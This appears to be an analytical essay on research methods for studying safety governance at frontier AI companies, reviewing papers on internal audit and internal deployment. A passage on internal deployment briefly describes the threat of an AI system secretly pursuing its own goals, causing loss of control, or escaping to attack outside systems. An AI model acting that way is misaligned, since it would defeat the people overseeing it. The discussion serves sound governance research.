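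Voluntary rules make poor natural experiments because companies choose whether to follow them. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Any later difference between Meta's reviews and theirs could come from the code or from whatever made Meta refuse. New York's RAISE Act is compulsory, but it resembles SB 53 and will bind many of the same companies, so it may not change much that researchers can measure.

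Researchers can study a sudden change inside one company instead of comparing different companies. If a new chief executive gives reviewers a veto, researchers can compare the company's releases before and after. But companies often tighten their rules after an unusually bad incident, and the next few releases would probably go better even without new rules, because such incidents are rare. A change made for an unrelated reason, such as the merger of two departments, would be more informative.

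## Conceptual synthesis and lessons from other industries

Conceptual synthesis builds a typology, model or proposal from existing theory and findings, without collecting new data. Researchers can use it to specify a rule before testing it in an experiment, which is useful because often no frontier AI company has adopted the rule yet. For example, before anyone can test whether reviewers should have a veto, someone has to work out who would hold it, what it would cover and why it might change a launch. Conceptual synthesis can explain what a review would need in order to change a release, but it can't show whether a review changed a particular release.

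Scholars often choose this kind of work because they don't have to persuade a company to open its files or an employee to risk a job. It is also relatively quick and cheap, and they can use it to study arrangements that don't exist yet.

### What makes it research

In a good conceptual paper, readers can follow each step from the sources to the conclusion and see where they disagree. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into claims, the grounds for them, and warrants, which are the assumptions that link the two. For example, a paper might argue that AI companies need internal auditors because large banks have them. The warrant is that whatever restrains risk-taking in a bank would also restrain it in an AI company. Authors often leave the warrant unstated, although it may be the weakest part of the argument.

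Researchers need to explain why they chose one source of ideas over another, because people can pick the industry that supports the view they already hold, such as nuclear power to argue for strict oversight or consumer software to argue against it.

Theory synthesis, one of the four common forms of conceptual paper, joins separate bodies of work into a single explanation, whereas a literature review only describes what each found. For example, a researcher could combine Edelman's work on symbolic compliance with Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch to explain how an effective safety review might become a formality without anyone breaking a rule.

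A theory adaptation revises an existing theory, as Bromley and Powell did when they extended decoupling to policies that organisations follow but that don't work.

A typology sorts cases along dimensions that explain why they differ. For example, the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word, and therefore in how easily the company could deceive the auditor. A typology can be circular. If a researcher defines "strong" reviews as those that change releases, the finding that strong reviews change releases is true by definition. *Developing Propositions, a Process Model, or a Typology?* (Cornelissen, 2017) lists circularity among the faults that reviewers most often find in typologies, drawing on reviews of papers Cornelissen handled as an editor of the *Academy of Management Review*.

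The fourth form, a model, predicts how one thing affects another. One such prediction is that as AI gets better at AI research, companies will gain more from keeping their best AI systems to themselves, and so will release them later or not at all.

### From a problem to a proposition that could fail

The research problem is to explain why some safety reviews change releases and others don't. This is usefully narrower than asking how companies should govern AI.

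The next step is to choose source theories, including at least one that conflicts with the others. Research on auditors and compliance officers suggests that reviewers need independence, because they criticise people who could damage their careers. But reviewers may also need to work closely with the engineers, who will tell a trusted colleague about a problem long before they tell an outsider. A paper that used only the first theory would almost certainly recommend more independence.

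The researcher then defines the main concepts so that others could recognise them. A reviewer might count as independent if the executive who wants the launch has no say over the reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal. A review might count as having changed a release if the company would have kept to its earlier launch plan without it.

Cornelissen advises authors to name the "causal agent" in a proposition, the attribute or choice that produces the effect. "Companies with independent reviewers delay more models", for example, describes only a correlation. Each proposition below gives a reason for the effect, and the last column gives an observation that would count against it.

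| Proposition | Why it might be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers object more often if the executive in charge of the launch has no power over their careers | They have less to lose | Equally bad test results lead to just as many objections from reviewers who report to that executive |
| Executives overrule reviewers less often if they must give the board written reasons | The board can blame them later | They overrule reviewers as often as before and submit the same stock reasons each time |
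| Reviews change more releases if they start before the company promises customers a date | A promised date is costly to move | Reviews that start late move launches just as often |

The researcher should then look for counterexamples, preferably among cases that weren't used to develop the argument. The propositions in the table describe tendencies, so one exception wouldn't refute them. A stronger proposition, such as "only reviewers with a veto can stop a launch", is easier to refute. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so if records showed that its advice was the reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the proposition would be false.

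Cornelissen wants propositions to be broad enough to guide later research, and he criticises those written as ready-to-test hypotheses. But the broader a proposition is, the harder it is to say what would refute it. In a field with so little data, it seems best to state the broad proposition and add at least one specific observation that would count against it.

### Designing an internal audit

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance about the most serious risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices a company would face if it gave internal auditors this job.

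An AI audit can cover the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, which includes release approvals and the power to override them. Employees, an outside firm or a mixture of the two can do the work, anywhere from once a year to continuously, through automated checks. Audits also differ in what auditors can access. Gomez and colleagues point out that organisation charts and policies show only how a company intends to make decisions. To find out what happens in practice, auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages.

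Some of the paper rests on evidence about AI companies. For example, it cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases at a time. It also describes real cases of restricted access, such as OpenAI letting Apollo Research inspect its models' internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate.

Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues rely on analogy, drawing heavily on the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, and on companies in other industries. They mention Monzo, a British bank that outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The example shows that a company can change its audit arrangement as it grows, but not that either arrangement worked. They cite no study that measures whether internal audit improves an organisation's decisions.

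Their ratings of the options are a matter of judgement. They give reasons for each rating but no scoring method. For sourcing, they rate four kinds of risk:

| Risk | In-house | Mixed | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Lack of expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

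The paper favours a mixed team under an in-house chief audit executive, but this choice depends on how the risks are weighted. If low, medium and high ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, the mixed team scores 5, the in-house team 7 and the outsourced team 8, with lower scores being better. If leaks count *w* times as much as each of the other risks, the in-house team scores 6 + *w* and the mixed team 3 + 2*w*, so the in-house team comes first when *w* is above 3. A company that feared the theft of its models more than anything else could reasonably accept every rating in the paper and still reject its preferred option.

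Two of the paper's other judgements look doubtful. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance because decision rights and oversight structures seldom change. But Anthropic replaced its main safety policy in February 2026 and had another version in force by July. They also count predictability as an advantage, because staff know when to expect the audits. But in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia used non-public data from the American audit regulator to study how large accounting firms inspect their own audits. He found that partners could often predict which of their audits the firm would inspect, and that their teams concentrated their effort on those. AI reviewers who knew which release an auditor would examine might likewise concentrate on that release.

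### Governing AI that never leaves the company

A second conceptual work, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), is a primer from Apollo Research on internal deployment, where only a company's own staff can use a model. Its first main concern is that a company might do AI research with AI that secretly pursues its own goals, and so lose control of that AI. The second is that a few people might use a powerful model nobody else knows about to gain power over a government.

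One proposal is for an internal team to test each highly advanced model before staff can use it for their work. The team would report to an oversight board, which would decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for what. Reviewing models at this earlier stage could change which employees get access to a model, rather than when customers do.

| | Internal audit paper | Internal deployment primer |
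|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How often companies release models, and cases of restricted access | Past cases of long internal use, and the wording of over 20 laws and bills |
| Analogy | Internal audit in banks and other organisations | American rules on dangerous toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides |
| Judgement | The ratings, and the preference for a mixed team | Which dangers matter most, and what powers the board should have |

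Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal deployment and that their own account of how internally deployed systems differ from public ones is speculative. Their firmest facts are about the past, such as OpenAI having GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

The legal review by Stix and colleagues shows that lawmakers have used words broad enough to cover internal use. Several American bills define a deployer as someone who uses an AI system "for internal use", though many of the texts were only proposals. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts research and testing before they are put into service. Stix and colleagues argue that reading the Act to cover internal use is consistent with this exemption. A company could reply that using a model to do AI research is itself research and therefore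 exempt, and only a court could settle the matter.

Stix and colleagues' comparison with other industries is weaker than it looks because of how they chose the cases. They reviewed seven kinds of product, including experimental aircraft and drugs, then concentrated on those where the effects of an accident could spread quickly and be hard to reverse, and where regulators already oversee use before a product goes on sale. Because they selected for such oversight, the cases show that governments can regulate products at this stage, but not that they usually do so in dangerous industries. Prototype cars are a possible counterexample, since American manufacturers can drive them on private tracks without federal approval. A crash there mostly endangers people on the track, which suggests that the need for oversight depends on whether the harm can spread. If so, the argument is strongest for models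 that could escape or attack systems outside the company.

One version of the proposal also leaves out the outside regulator found in the pesticide system it borrows from. A pesticide manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse it, but in this version the AI company would appoint its own board. Stix and colleagues note that a company might disband or overrule such a board. As an alternative, they suggest staffing the board from government agencies once models become a national security concern, which is closer to the pesticide system. They also recommend that experts test models for hidden goals before internal use. Apollo specialises in such tests, so it could benefit if companies followed the advice.

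### When to borrow from another industry

A researcher who wants to borrow a practice from another industry should first check that it works there. They should then identify which features made it work and ask whether AI companies have those features or could find substitutes for them.

American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a programme run by NASA. NASA can't punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its teams inspect members' plants. The table applies the test to these practices and to internal audit in banking.

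| Practice | What probably helped | Do AI companies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports by pilots | Many pilots do similar work, so a report need not reveal who wrote it | Often not, because few people attend a release review |
| Inspections by other nuclear operators | The utilities competed little, and an accident at one threatened them all | They compete fiercely, though an incident at one could bring stricter rules for all |
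| Internal audit in banks | Auditors have settled standards and many similar transactions to sample, and bank supervisors can demand their findings | Safety standards are immature, major releases are few and regulators have weaker powers |

A practice from another industry can sometimes work in AI companies even when they lack some of the features it relies on. Auditors couldn't draw a useful sample from only three or so major releases a year, but they could examine every release. They could also use the company's own safety framework as the standard. They could then report whether an executive had skipped a required review, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

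The evidence that internal audit works is mildly encouraging. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, examined fraud, bribery and misleading disclosures, and the version published in 2015 reported that such misconduct was less likely at companies with better internal audit. Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues (2022), in *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality*, found that companies with better internal audit invested more efficiently, especially if they were complex or had many investment opportunities. Frontier AI companies fit both descriptions, though their efficient investments aren't necessarily safe.

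Neither result shows that the auditors caused the improvement, because well-run companies may have both good auditors and honest managers. A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, initially found that companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits. Its authors had expected the opposite. Perhaps companies with bigger problems invest more in auditors.

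The misconduct result is the most relevant to AI companies, because an executive who bypasses a safety review is also breaking rules. It is much less reason to think that internal auditors would notice a badly designed test for dangerous capabilities.

### The three lines of defence

Banks usually treat internal audit as the last of three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take risks in their daily work, such as traders. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and monitor whether traders respect them. Internal auditors check both. In an AI company, the first line would be the research and product teams, and a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would belong to the second.

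Regulators recommended the three lines of defence model after the financial crisis, and banks in many countries now use it, but Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, describe its origins as opaque and its effectiveness as untested. Some critics think it reduces accountability by spreading responsibility for risk too widely. For example, a trader may take more risk believing that the second line will catch any mistake, while the second line relies on the auditors.

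Banks have also found the lines hard to draw. *Operational risk and the three lines of defence*, a study of British financial institutions, found no common understanding of them. In *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks said the model needed almost constant revision. Some had placed risk controllers among front-office staff, which was expensive and made the first line top-heavy. Others, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, had added intermediate lines or assigned staff to lines by what they did instead of by department.

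AI companies would probably have the same trouble. A safety researcher may build an AI system's safeguards, which is first-line work, and then help to judge whether they are good enough, which is second-line work. The three-lines model could still be useful as a list of questions about who takes the risk, who challenges them, and who checks the challengers. But its use in banks is a poor reason to adopt it, because we know so little about whether it helps them.

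### Can it justify anything?

Critics can object that a skilled author could defend almost any design in this way. Gomez and colleagues list advantages and disadvantages for every option and let each company choose according to its appetite for risk. A company that wanted a weak audit could have its own staff read policy documents once a year, then quote the paper on how secure, predictable and undemanding these choices are.

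The objection is a good one, but it doesn't account for what the paper rules out. Gomez and colleagues state clearly that auditors who see only policies can't verify that anyone follows them. If the company claimed that the toothless audit showed its release reviews worked, that claim would therefore contradict the paper. A conceptual argument can't be defended in this way if it rules nothing out.

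Defenders of conceptual work also reply that it tells empirical researchers what to look for. A researcher who has read the internal audit paper would know to ask an AI company for records of overrides and escalations as well as its organisation chart. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep their best models internal for longer, or permanently, as AI took over more AI research. Later in 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected something similar.

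Those interviews collected opinions about the future, but dates would be a better test. For each major model, including any that customers never got, a researcher could record when staff began using it for ordinary work and when customers got access. The quick releases that Buck and Anders describe don't fit the prediction by Stix and colleagues so far, but they don't refute it, because it was about more capable systems. If AI comes to do most of the research at these companies and the gap between the two dates is still short, the prediction will have been wrong.
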